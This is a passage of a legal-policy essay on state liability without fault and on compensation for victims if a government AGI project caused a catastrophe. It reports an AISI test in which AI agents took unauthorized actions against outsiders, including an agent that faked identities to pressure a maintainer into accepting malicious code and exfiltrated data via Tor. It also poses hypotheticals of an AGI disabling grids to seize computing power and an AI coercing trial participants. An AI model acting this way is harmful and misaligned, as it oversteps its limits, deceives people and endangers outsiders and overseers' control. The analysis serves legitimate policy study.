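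Supporters also point to speed, a weaker argument. Payment can be quick once Congress has passed an act, but only if the rules are simple. RECA's fixed payments require little more than proof of residence and a diagnosis. The Hermit's Peak act provides for full compensation, and payment takes longer. The Camp Lejeune act let people sue with an easier burden of proof, and most of them are still waiting. A program that is both fast and exact would need many more staff than Congress has usually provided.

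The main objection is that payment depends on political attention, as it did with private bills before 1946. Congress covered some ZIP codes and not others, let RECA lapse while people were still getting sick, and set deadlines that exclude anyone who falls ill too late. A person first diagnosed with a Camp Lejeune cancer in 2026 cannot file a new claim, however strong the evidence.

Defenders can reply that elected representatives should decide how to spend public money on losses the law does not require the government to cover. This is fair when a disaster is unprecedented and nobody could have set the terms earlier. It is less persuasive for escaped burns and weapons tests, because the government knew these programs could hurt people and could have decided beforehand how to pay them. Vaccine manufacturers got terms in advance in 1976 because the government needed their product. Disaster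 victims have no product to withhold, and those with small or scattered losses have the least leverage. Congress never passed a relief act for homeowners who, like Nelms, blamed sonic booms for cracks in their walls.

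## Have any governments accepted liability without fault?

Several governments have accepted liability without fault, within limits. Since 1919, French courts have made the state pay for harm from some dangerous activities without proof of fault. Britain accepts a similar duty at government nuclear sites, and a 1972 treaty requires countries that launch spacecraft to pay for damage on the ground in other countries. The best-known payments have been small. When a ruling by Britain's highest court made a very large one possible, Parliament canceled the claims.

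### The fort outside Paris

On March 4, 1916, a fort full of grenades exploded just north of Paris. The army had been storing them there since 1915, close to a large built-up area, and constantly moved them in and out to supply the front. An industrialist asked the Minister of War to compensate him for the damage. The minister refused, and the industrialist appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

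In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), the Conseil d'État ruled for the claimant. It found that the army had worked in makeshift conditions under the pressure of war and had exposed people living nearby to more risk than neighbors normally bear. If this risk led to an accident apart from any act of war, the state had to pay regardless of fault. The court sent the claim back to the minister to settle the amount.

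Revue générale du droit's *Section III* (2020), a textbook chapter, explains that the war excused the makeshift storage, though the government commissioner, who advised the court, had argued that the army was at fault. Liability for risk let the court compensate someone who would probably have lost under a fault rule. The Texas City victims made a similar argument 34 years later and lost.

In a commentary in Revue générale du droit's *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* (2014), a critic of the time worried about how far the rule would extend. He asked whether every building that houses a public service would now count as an abnormal risk to its neighbors, even in peacetime. He wanted victims of a munitions explosion to be compensated even if a criminal or an enemy had caused it.

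French law started from the maxim that the sovereign can do no wrong, which Justice Jackson mocked in *Dalehite*. French judges therefore would not declare the state at fault, but they could order it to pay without finding fault, and from the early 19th century they did so when public works damaged private property. They did not accept general liability for the state's faults until the early 20th century.

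### What a French claimant has to show

The Conseil d'État later extended liability for risk to police firearms and then to what French lawyers call dangerous methods. The first such method was housing young offenders in semi-open institutions. Society benefits if this helps them reform, but people nearby face a greater risk than if the offenders were locked up. The same reasoning covers some psychiatric patients living outside the hospital and prisoners on leave.

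The conditions vary with the source of the danger:

| Source of the danger | Leading case | Who can claim without proving fault | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions stored near homes | *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919) | Neighbors | Risk beyond what neighbors normally face; no act of war |
| Police firearms | *Lecomte* (1949) | Bystanders | Harm more serious than people should have to bear in return for policing |
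| Semi-open institutions for young offenders | *Thouzellier* (1956) | Outsiders | A special risk; the harm need not be serious |
| An exceptionally dangerous road | *Dalleau* (1973) | Road users | Exceptional danger, which courts almost never find |
| A new medical treatment | *Gomez* (1990) | The patient | A special risk and exceptional, abnormally serious harm |

French courts generally do not let people who use a public service rely on liability for risk, because the courts assume that users have accepted the danger. *Gomez*, decided by an appeals court in Lyon, is an exception and may be the closest precedent for an untested technology. The risk came from the treatment's novelty, so the patient did not have to show that the doctors were at fault.

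A person shot by the police has to prove fault if the police were aiming at them, but not if they were a bystander. Courts have also refused to treat tear gas as a dangerous thing, most recently in a 2024 ruling listed in a course table from Université Paris 1.

Another line of French cases covers activities that carry no particular risk. It rests on the principle that citizens should share public burdens equally, much like the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Armstrong*. Claimants usually have to show that their harm is serious and special, meaning that it falls on a few people rather than on everyone. The requirement of special harm could defeat many claims after a disaster that hurt most of the population.

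The French state is still not liable for damage from military operations, as the Conseil d'État confirmed in 2010. Many people exposed to France's nuclear tests in Algeria and Polynesia also had to wait for a special compensation statute, which parliament passed that year.

### What Britain accepted in 1947

Britain passed its general waiver of immunity, the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*, a year after the FTCA. The Act makes the Crown, here meaning the central government, subject to "all those liabilities in tort" that a private person would have for certain kinds of wrong, including breaches of the common-law duties that come with owning or controlling property. The FTCA's wording, on which Nelms lost his sonic boom case, is narrower.

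The reference to property matters because English law makes landowners strictly liable in some circumstances. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, though he had not been careless himself. If a government department keeps something unusually dangerous on its land and it escapes, a neighbor can make the same claim against the department.

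English judges have kept this rule narrow. In 1946 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim of a government inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the site. Later judges limited the rule to property damage. If an explosion destroyed a family's house and killed the father, the family would therefore have to prove negligence to recover damages for his death.

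The 1947 Act also preserved the Crown's powers to defend the country and train its forces. Until 1987, it barred most suits by service members injured by fellow members on duty or on military premises, if the injury qualified for a pension. Parliament then repealed that bar for future injuries, although a minister can revive it for a war or national emergency. Congress has never made a comparable change to the Feres doctrine.

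### Contaminated land beside a weapons plant

Britain accepted liability without fault for nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the holder of a site license must make sure nuclear material on the site does not injure anyone or damage anyone else's property. Anyone harmed by a breach is entitled to compensation without proving carelessness. The Crown does not need a license, but section 9 gives it the same duty when a government department uses a site for work that would otherwise require one.

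The Ministry of Defence had to pay under the Act after radioactive material from the Atomic Weapons Establishment contaminated part of a neighboring estate. According to Estates Gazette, nobody told the owner, Blue Circle Industries, at the time. The company's senior managers learned of the contamination in 1993, while negotiating to sell the estate for around £10 million, and the buyer withdrew. The weapons establishment spent nearly £350,000 removing the material but denied that it owed anything more.

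The ministry argued that the contamination had affected only a tiny part of the estate and that the rest had merely acquired a stigma. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that radioactivity damages land if it physically changes the land and makes it less useful or valuable. Estates Gazette reports that the court set compensation at £5,216,930.70 plus interest.

This left claimants better off than the people living near Hanford, who had to sue the contractors instead of the government. But the British duty has limits. In an earlier case, a family sued because radioactive dust had reduced the value of their home, and they lost because the judge did not consider the dust physical damage to the house. The Act also excludes harm from enemy attack and caps the total compensation for each accident, leaving Parliament to decide how to pay valid claims above the cap.

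### How Parliament canceled the Burmah Oil claims

In 1942, as Japanese troops advanced through Burma, a British commander ordered the destruction of oil installations near Rangoon so that the Japanese could not use them. His men carried out the order the day before the city fell. The owners, companies in the Burmah Oil group, first sued in Burma and lost. They then sued the British government in Scotland, where they had 20 years to bring a claim.

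The House of Lords ruled for the companies three to two in April 1964. According to *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, a case summary, the judges held that the government could lawfully destroy the property but had to pay for it, unless the damage happened in the course of battle. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Caltex*, which concerned oil terminals in Manila.

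The decision exposed the government to large claims. Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that Burmah Oil was claiming more than £31 million and eight other claimants about £8 million, according to the official record (Hansard, *War Damage Bill*). With simple interest, the total was about £84 million. The government had already paid claimants about £10 million to rebuild in Burma, including £4¾ million to Burmah Oil.

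The *War Damage Act 1965*, which Parliament passed in June, abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act." The Lords had voted to remove the retroactive part, but the Commons insisted on it. The claimants could ask the courts to award their legal costs.

MacDermot had a good argument against the judges' distinction. If a commander blew up a factory before the enemy arrived, the owner would receive full compensation, but if he shelled it a day later for the same reason, the owner would get nothing. MacDermot also thought it unfair to pay shareholders in full when war widows had to live on modest pensions. These are better reasons to change the law for future wars than to cancel claims already in court.

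He defended the retroactive part by pointing out that nobody had relied on the old law. Neither the commander who ordered the demolition nor the owners who helped had acted because they expected the owners to be paid. The previous government had also warned the company in writing that it would introduce legislation if the company won. But the government was still a party to the case and had lost on the main legal question.

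The size of the claims mattered. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 12 May 1965 vol 712 cc526-609* (1965), an opponent quoted MacDermot's earlier remark that "if only 6d. [sixpence, a small coin] were involved nobody would trouble to legislate." The company's supporters suggested it would reduce its claim to about £17 million, but MacDermot answered that this was still a very large sum.

### A Soviet reactor falls on Canada

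The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, the victim's government has to prove fault. A government makes the claim for its citizens, who do not have to go to court in the launching state first. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the treaty during the Cold War.

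*Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite powered by a uranium reactor, broke up over northwestern Canada on January 24, 1978. Canada's claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), states that debris landed in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and that some of it was lethally radioactive. The Soviet government had not warned Canada and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. Canadian teams searched for and removed debris until October.

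Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the operation and claimed C$6,041,174.70, one day before the treaty's one-year deadline. In *After the Fall*, Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain that Canada left out the cost of American help and costs it would have had anyway, such as regular staff pay. It also did not ask for interest.

No one reported an injury, so the claim depended on whether the cleanup counted as damage. The treaty covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, but it does not mention search costs. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that international law required Canada to limit the harm. This seems right, because excluding search costs would give a country a stronger claim if it left radioactive debris where people might find it.

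The Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what the operation had cost. The payment was a full and final settlement, and the agreement did not acknowledge liability. A Canadian official told UPI (1981), "This is the best deal we could get." *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* argues that the two governments did not apply the treaty in reaching the settlement.

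Canada had little reason to hold out for more. If negotiations fail, either government can request a claims commission, but the award is binding only if both have agreed that it will be. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989) calls it an oversimplification to treat the half payment as proof that the treaty is inadequate, because the negotiators also considered earlier settlements, politics and whether it was worth continuing to argue. These considerations explain why Canada accepted the offer, but they also show how much the amount depended on bargaining, even though the treaty had removed the question of fault.

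### What the United States has promised in space

As a party to the treaty, the United States has accepted strict liability to other countries for one kind of dangerous government activity. According to Schwartz and Berlin, when the Skylab space station was about to fall in 1979, NASA's general counsel said that claimants would only have to show that Skylab had caused the damage. The debris landed in Australia, which made no claim.

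The treaty does not cover a launching state's own citizens. In March 2024, a piece of hardware discarded from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Naples, Florida. If it had hit a house in Canada, the Canadian government could have claimed under the treaty without proving fault. An American homeowner has to prove negligence, so people abroad have the better claim in this case, unlike in most accidents.

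Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers strict liability and shared compensation funds for AI harm that crosses borders, but expects rivalry between states to make agreement difficult. The space treaty gives some reason for hope, since the two main rivals of the time accepted it, though they may have found this easier because they expected to pay so little. A Canadian newspaper counted at least 45 cases before Skylab of debris landing in another country, and mentioned only one casualty, a cow in Cuba.

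### China's State Compensation Law

China could also run a state AI project. Its State Compensation Law, passed in 1994 and amended in 2010 and 2012, lets people claim compensation for specified wrongs by government bodies, such as unlawful detention, beatings and unlawful fines. For most administrative acts, the claimant has to show that officials acted illegally. But in criminal cases, someone who has served a sentence and is then acquitted at a retrial can claim without proving that anyone was careless.

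The law sets compensation for a death, including funeral costs, at 20 times the average annual wage. Foreigners can claim too, but China may restrict their rights if their own country restricts the rights of Chinese citizens.

An accident in a lawful program does not fit easily into this scheme. If a state-owned company ran the project, victims might do better to sue it, because China's Civil Code imposes strict liability for highly dangerous operations. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would treat AI development as highly dangerous, or would allow such a suit against a program the leadership considered important.

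### Would such a promise survive a large loss?

France's experience suggests that a government can afford some liability without fault. The French rule has lasted more than a century, although the courts have limited it by excluding military operations and most users of public services. That record does not show that a country could afford unlimited liability for a catastrophe.

There is little sign that liability without fault made these governments more careful. The Soviet Union had joined the space treaty before it launched *Cosmos 954*. After the satellite crashed, it stopped launching reactor satellites for about two years and added a way to eject the reactor core, but it did so before agreeing to pay Canada anything. Embarrassment explains these changes at least as well as the C$3 million settlement does. In Britain, the strict duty did not lead anyone to tell Blue Circle promptly about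 the contamination. An agency that must pay for any harm it causes still has a reason to keep quiet about harm nobody has noticed, unless the law also requires it to report accidents.

The Burmah Oil case is the most worrying precedent, but Parliament had never promised to pay for such losses, and the judges' ruling surprised the government. A legislature would probably find it politically harder to cancel a right it had deliberately created. The British government paid Blue Circle after the court's ruling, and the United States kept its 1976 promise to people harmed by the swine flu vaccine, though neither government had to pay a large amount.

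MacDermot's argument about reliance could still defeat almost any accident victim's claim. The people near the French fort did not choose their homes because of compensation law, and neither do most people who live near a dangerous program. If a legislature may cancel any right that victims were not relying on when the harm occurred, it can wait to see how much it would owe before deciding whether to keep its promise to pay.

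## What could victims recover if a government AGI project caused a catastrophe?

If a federal agency ran the project and nobody broke a binding rule, most victims would probably have no right to payment from the United States. Service members' families would receive benefits, and everyone else would depend on insurance or on Congress. Victims would have a better chance of compensation if a private company ran the system, because they could sue the company. In either case, the government might be able to keep the most important evidence secret.

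### How close is such a project?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the commission's top recommendation.

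The government has since sought more control over private AI companies without taking them over. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. The dissenting judge did not think a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). A judge in California had ruled against the government in a related case in August.

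Some politicians want the public to own part of these companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a federal fund half the equity in large AI companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full and partial government ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support.

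The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concluded in mid-2026 that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization." It predicted that the leading companies would stay private but operate more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure.

### Four forms a project could take

If a federal agency built and ran the system with its own staff, victims would have to sue the United States under the FTCA and overcome its exceptions.

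The agency could instead hire a company to run the system, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at Hanford. The 2024 commission seems to have had something like this in mind, since it wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI companies. Victims could sue the contractor, but it would have a defense for whatever the government had ordered.

The government could also leave a company in private hands and direct its work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, although lawyers dispute whether it could support a takeover of AI development. The Act also protects companies from liability for complying with its orders. It is unclear whether that protection covers claims by injured strangers or only claims by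 customers whose orders the company had to set aside. Either way, a specific order would help the company defend itself. For example, if the Pentagon made it remove a safeguard and people died as a result, the company could argue that the government made the decision that caused the deaths.

Finally, the government could own part of a company without running it. Victims would then sue the company as they would any other. Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's torts and that sovereign immunity would still apply. He thinks the main risk to the government would be political, because voters might blame it for failing to prevent the harm.

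Under Sanders's bill, the federal fund would vote its shares in AI companies and name directors, but the bill doesn't provide compensation for people those companies harm. It also forbids using the fund to help an insolvent company. If damages bankrupted a company, the public's half ownership would give the unpaid victims nothing. They could try to sue the United States over how the government's directors had voted, but a court would very likely treat those votes as policy judgments.

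### The British test

A government body has already run AI agents that acted against outsiders. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of the actions.

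In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files containing harmful code.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

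AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. Other conditions were lapses. Some prompts wrongly led an agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

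### What if an American agency had run the test?

Suppose a federal agency in Maryland had made the same choices, the maintainer had approved the code, and the code had shut down the computers of a hospital in Ohio. The FTCA covers only the negligent or wrongful acts of government employees. Its definition of an employee includes "persons acting on behalf of a federal agency," and the hospital could argue that the AI agent was such a person. That argument would probably fail, because courts read waivers of immunity narrowly. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because patent law requires an inventor to be an individual, meaning a human being.

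The hospital would therefore have to show that a person did something wrong. If a federal security tester had deliberately broken into the hospital's network as part of an assignment, the hospital could have sued for trespass, which the intentional-tort exception does not list. When an AI agent does the same thing, there may be no employee who intended it. Replacing the tester with an agent may thus eliminate the hospital's trespass claim. If everyone handled the agent carefully, the hospital would lose, as Nelms did over the sonic boom.

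Whether the staff were careless depends partly on what they should have expected. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behavior this severe, which is a reasonable defense for the first agency to have such an incident but a much weaker one for agencies that have one later.

The hospital would also have to overcome the discretionary-function exception. Clear evidence that officials understood the risk would help the hospital show that they were careless, but it would also help the government show that they had weighed the risk against the value of a realistic test. A court would probably protect the decisions to allow internet access and disable the filters. It might treat the lack of live monitoring as a choice about how to use staff, as the Supreme Court treated the spot checks in *Varig*. Under *Berkovitz*, a plaintiff needs a binding rule, and AISI's own guidelines only recommend adapting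 containment to each test.

The faulty prompts would be the hospital's best evidence, because nobody chose to write them incorrectly. But agents with correct instructions also misbehaved in some runs, so the hospital might be unable to prove that the faulty prompts caused the attack. The intentional-tort exception does cover deceit, and the government could also argue that the claim arose from deceit because the agent had lied to get its code approved.

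### A blackout in New York and Ontario

Suppose the Department of Energy builds an AGI system in Virginia. The department's rules let the test director decide what access the system has, and the director connects it to the internet to make a test more realistic. While trying to get more computing power, the system disables hospital networks and power companies in New York and Ontario for several days.

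The failures kill 200 people: 120 civilians in New York, 30 service members on duty there, and 50 people in Ontario. Power surges and fires also destroy $4 billion of property in New York.

The civilians' families could file FTCA claims. They would have to show that an employee was careless and that New York law would make a private person liable. Even then they would probably lose, because the director had discretion over whether to connect the system, and that decision involved weighing safety against the aims of the test.

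The *Feres* doctrine would bar the service members' families from suing, and they would receive benefits instead. If each family got the $523,000 that Cameron Beck's widow and son received, the payments would total about $16 million, plus monthly benefits.

The foreign-country exception would bar the Ontario families' claims, even though the mistake happened in Virginia. They could probably sue the United States in Ontario, but they would have trouble collecting. Canada could negotiate a payment for them, as Iran and Japan did for their citizens.

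The property owners would face the same problems under the FTCA as the civilians' families. A takings claim would also fail, because the department neither intended the damage nor should have expected it as the probable result of the test. Insurance would cover some of the loss, but many commercial property policies exclude or limit damage from cyber incidents. An insurer that took over an owner's claim would have no better chance against the government than the owner.

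| Victims | Likely result of a claim against the United States | Main obstacle | Other possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 civilians killed in New York | Lose | Discretionary-function exception | Life insurance; a relief act |
| 30 service members killed on duty | Lose | *Feres* doctrine | Military and veterans' benefits |
| 50 people killed in Ontario | Lose | Foreign-country exception | A suit in Ontario; a settlement with Canada |
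| Owners of $4 billion of property | Lose | Discretionary-function exception; no taking | Property insurance; a relief act |

Congress would probably pass a relief act for American victims, since it has acted fastest after sudden disasters with an obvious federal cause. It provided money on this scale after the Hermit's Peak fire. But no one could predict how much it would pay for a death.

If the Air Force had run the system, it could have paid the civilians and property owners under the Military Claims Act without finding anyone at fault, and the Canadians under the Foreign Claims Act. The Department of Energy has no authority to pay claims under either act.

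### If someone broke a binding rule

Now suppose a department regulation required staff to disconnect the system from the internet before every test, and an engineer forgot. The discretionary-function exception would no longer apply. The civilians' families and the property owners would probably win if they could show that disconnecting the system would have prevented the disaster. The Judgment Fund has no fixed limit, although $4 billion would be more than seven times the FTCA payments the Treasury recorded in fiscal 2022. The service members' families and the Canadians would still lose.

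Victims' claims would depend heavily on the wording of the rule. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AGI project set risk thresholds at which development must stop, and that a board of technical experts have legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. If staff trained a model past a threshold or without the board's approval, victims could point to a broken rule. Such a board could make the project much safer, but if it approved a model and turned out to be wrong, its approval would be a protected decision and would not give victims a claim.

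### If a contractor ran the system

All four groups could sue a contractor, because the *Feres* doctrine and the foreign-country exception protect only the United States. However, a judge might decide that the Canadians should bring their case in Ontario.

If the government ordered the company to connect the system to the internet, the company would have a strong defense under *Yearsley*. If the contract left that decision to the company, the victims could argue negligence and perhaps strict liability.

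No court has settled whether developing or testing advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that it should count as one, because some risk to computer systems remains whatever precautions a developer takes. Courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. AI is now in common use, which is an objection to Porcaro's argument, though a weaker one for an experimental AGI system than for an office chatbot.

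Even if the victims won, $4 billion in property damage could exceed the company's insurance and assets, so they might be paid in full only if the government indemnified the company.

### If the system was in combat use

Suppose instead that the armed forces were using the system to attack an enemy's power grid during a war, and it spread to New York and Ontario. The combatant-activities exception would bar every FTCA claim. Under *Koohi*, it would not matter that the victims were civilians far from the fighting or that an operator had broken a binding rule. The Military Claims Act would not help either, because it covers only noncombat activities.

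A company that supplied or ran the system would have less protection from liability than the makers of Aegis had. After *Hencely*, it would have to show that the military had ordered or authorized the conduct that caused the harm.

The government's immunity would be less certain if the attack were a single peacetime operation or if a civilian intelligence agency carried it out. But the government could still rely on the discretionary-function exception, because launching a cyberattack is plainly a policy decision.

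### Businesses that lose only money

A blackout lasting several days would also cost businesses lost sales, perhaps more than the $4 billion in property damage. Most of these businesses would have no claim even if the government had no immunity, because state law generally does not let people recover for negligence that cost them money but did not injure them or damage their property.

In 1997 part of an office tower's wall collapsed onto Madison Avenue in New York City, and the city closed 15 blocks for about two weeks. A nearby delicatessen sued the building's owner for lost business. New York's highest court rejected the claim in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001) because it saw no fair way to separate the delicatessen from everyone else who had lost money. The same court had limited liability for blackouts in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), holding that a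 tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the city's 1977 blackout could not sue the power company over lighting that his landlord had paid for.

In the hypothetical blackout, a restaurant whose kitchen burned down could claim for the kitchen, but one that only had to close could not claim for lost sales. Strict liability might not help because, as Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied it to risks of physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. An AGI system that caused a financial panic instead of a blackout could wipe out savings across the country and leave hardly anyone with a valid claim.

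This rule makes sense because one careless act can disrupt millions of people's business, and unlimited liability could bankrupt almost any defendant. That reason is weaker when the defendant is the United States, although taxpayers would still have to pay. Congress can cover economic losses in a relief act, as it did after the Hermit's Peak fire.

### Evidence the government keeps secret

A victim who needs to prove that someone broke a containment rule may not be allowed to see the rule. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security.

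The Supreme Court set out the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), also an FTCA case. An Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued. They asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who therefore treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

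The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Chief Justice Vinson held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that the judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If there is, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private. The widows' need for the evidence affected how closely the judge should examine the government's claim, but it could not overcome a valid claim, however great the need. The Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew members testify, and Vinson thought the widows should have tried that first. The widows later settled for $170,000.

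The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It revealed little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the plane lacked heat shields that Air Force technical orders had required to reduce the risk of fire. A plaintiff now needs this kind of violation under *Berkovitz*. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but the Third Circuit refused in 2005 because it thought the Air Force could reasonably have claimed that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked.

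The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege when victims sue a contractor. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, an American frigate. One sailor's estate sued the makers of the ship's automatic antimissile gun. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal because the estate could not prove its case without secret information about how the weapon worked.

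Leaks do not necessarily help victims. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm whether the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already concluded that it had. The Court reasoned that confirmation from people who had worked for the CIA could do harm that outside reports had not.

Secrecy is sometimes justified for an AGI project, since an enemy might use a system's internal records to copy or attack it. But in the New York blackout, those records might be the only proof that the engineer forgot to disconnect the system. The families could still use logs from the hospitals and power companies, which would probably show how the system got in, but not who had left it connected to the internet.

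## Should a law creating a national AGI project accept strict liability?

A law creating a national AGI project should probably accept strict liability for deaths, injuries and property damage, up to a large stated limit. That would compensate people who would otherwise have no claim. It would do less to make officials careful, because they would not pay the damages themselves. Congress would need separate safety rules for that.

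### Do damages make officials careful?

Companies pay damages out of their profits, but government agencies pay them with taxpayers' money. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that even if a government gave up its immunity for AI harms, the threat of damages would be unlikely to sway officials, who respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Weil, a law professor, concedes this even though he wants liability to be the main way of governing private AI companies.

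Levinson's *Making Government Pay* (2000) makes a similar argument about compensation for constitutional violations. If governments respond to votes rather than prices, making them pay for the harm they do will not necessarily reduce it.

Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, agrees that politics drives officials but thinks damages can still influence them. Money spent on judgments cannot go to the programs that elected officials want to fund, so judgments hurt those officials politically. His evidence is that legislatures keep passing immunity statutes, which they would have little reason to do if judgments did not affect them. This shows that legislators care about judgments, but not that the people running a program do, since the Judgment Fund normally pays instead of the program.

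Congress could make the project pay part of any judgment against it. Agencies must already repay the Judgment Fund for employment-discrimination judgments. Officials can be sensitive to such costs. To save money, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers decided not to buy all the land behind the Houston dams. A very large charge might lead the project to cut its safety staff, or Congress to replace the money. A capped charge, such as the first $100 million of each loss, would be less likely to do either.

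Lawsuits can also reveal what went wrong, which may worry officials more than paying damages. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies finding that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the financial penalties do. But strict liability weakens this effect, because a plaintiff who must prove only causation, not fault, has much less reason to investigate the defendant's safety procedures.

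Ramakrishnan doubts that this matters much for private AI companies, because plaintiffs still look for misconduct to win larger awards. Families suing OpenAI over suicides, for example, have accused it of rushing its safety tests. Plaintiffs suing the United States would gain less from evidence of misconduct, since the FTCA bars punitive damages and no jury hears the case. A law that accepts strict liability should therefore require an independent investigation and a public report after every serious accident.

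### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

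Because of the FTCA's bar on punitive damages, a federal project that caused the same accident would owe at most the $10 million.

Repealing the bar would not make Weil's proposal work well. The threat of paying $2 billion deters a company because its owners would lose the money. If the government were the defendant, taxpayers would pay $2 billion to people who had lost $10 million, and the officials who took the risk might be barely affected. Near misses could still usefully trigger political oversight. Congress could require the AGI project to stop the activity and account for it publicly after an incident like the one in the British test, where an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

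### Rules that apply before the harm

Ramakrishnan thinks liability cannot be the main safeguard even for private companies. Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers, since plaintiffs can use the findings. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

He also argues that strict liability can give worse incentives than negligence when a loss would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. The safer release carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence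 rule, it might escape liability by taking more care. A cap on the government's strict liability would have the same flaw, because a project would owe the same amount for any damage above the cap.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. Weil objects that no regulator knows what rules would make very capable AI safe, whereas strict liability rewards developers for finding new precautions. That objection is weaker when the developer is an agency that is barely affected by damages. But Weil also points out that nationalization would weaken most regulation, partly because the government would be regulating itself. A safety board for a national project would need members the project's director could not overrule or dismiss.

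Another approach is to charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a program in which AI developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover their liability for disasters. The fee would depend on expert surveys on how likely particular disasters are. If Congress charged a national project such a fee, officials would have to find the money before starting a risky run, which is harder to ignore than a lawsuit years later. The estimates would be rough, though, and Congress could defeat the purpose by raising the project's budget to cover the fee.

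### Should taxpayers bear the loss?

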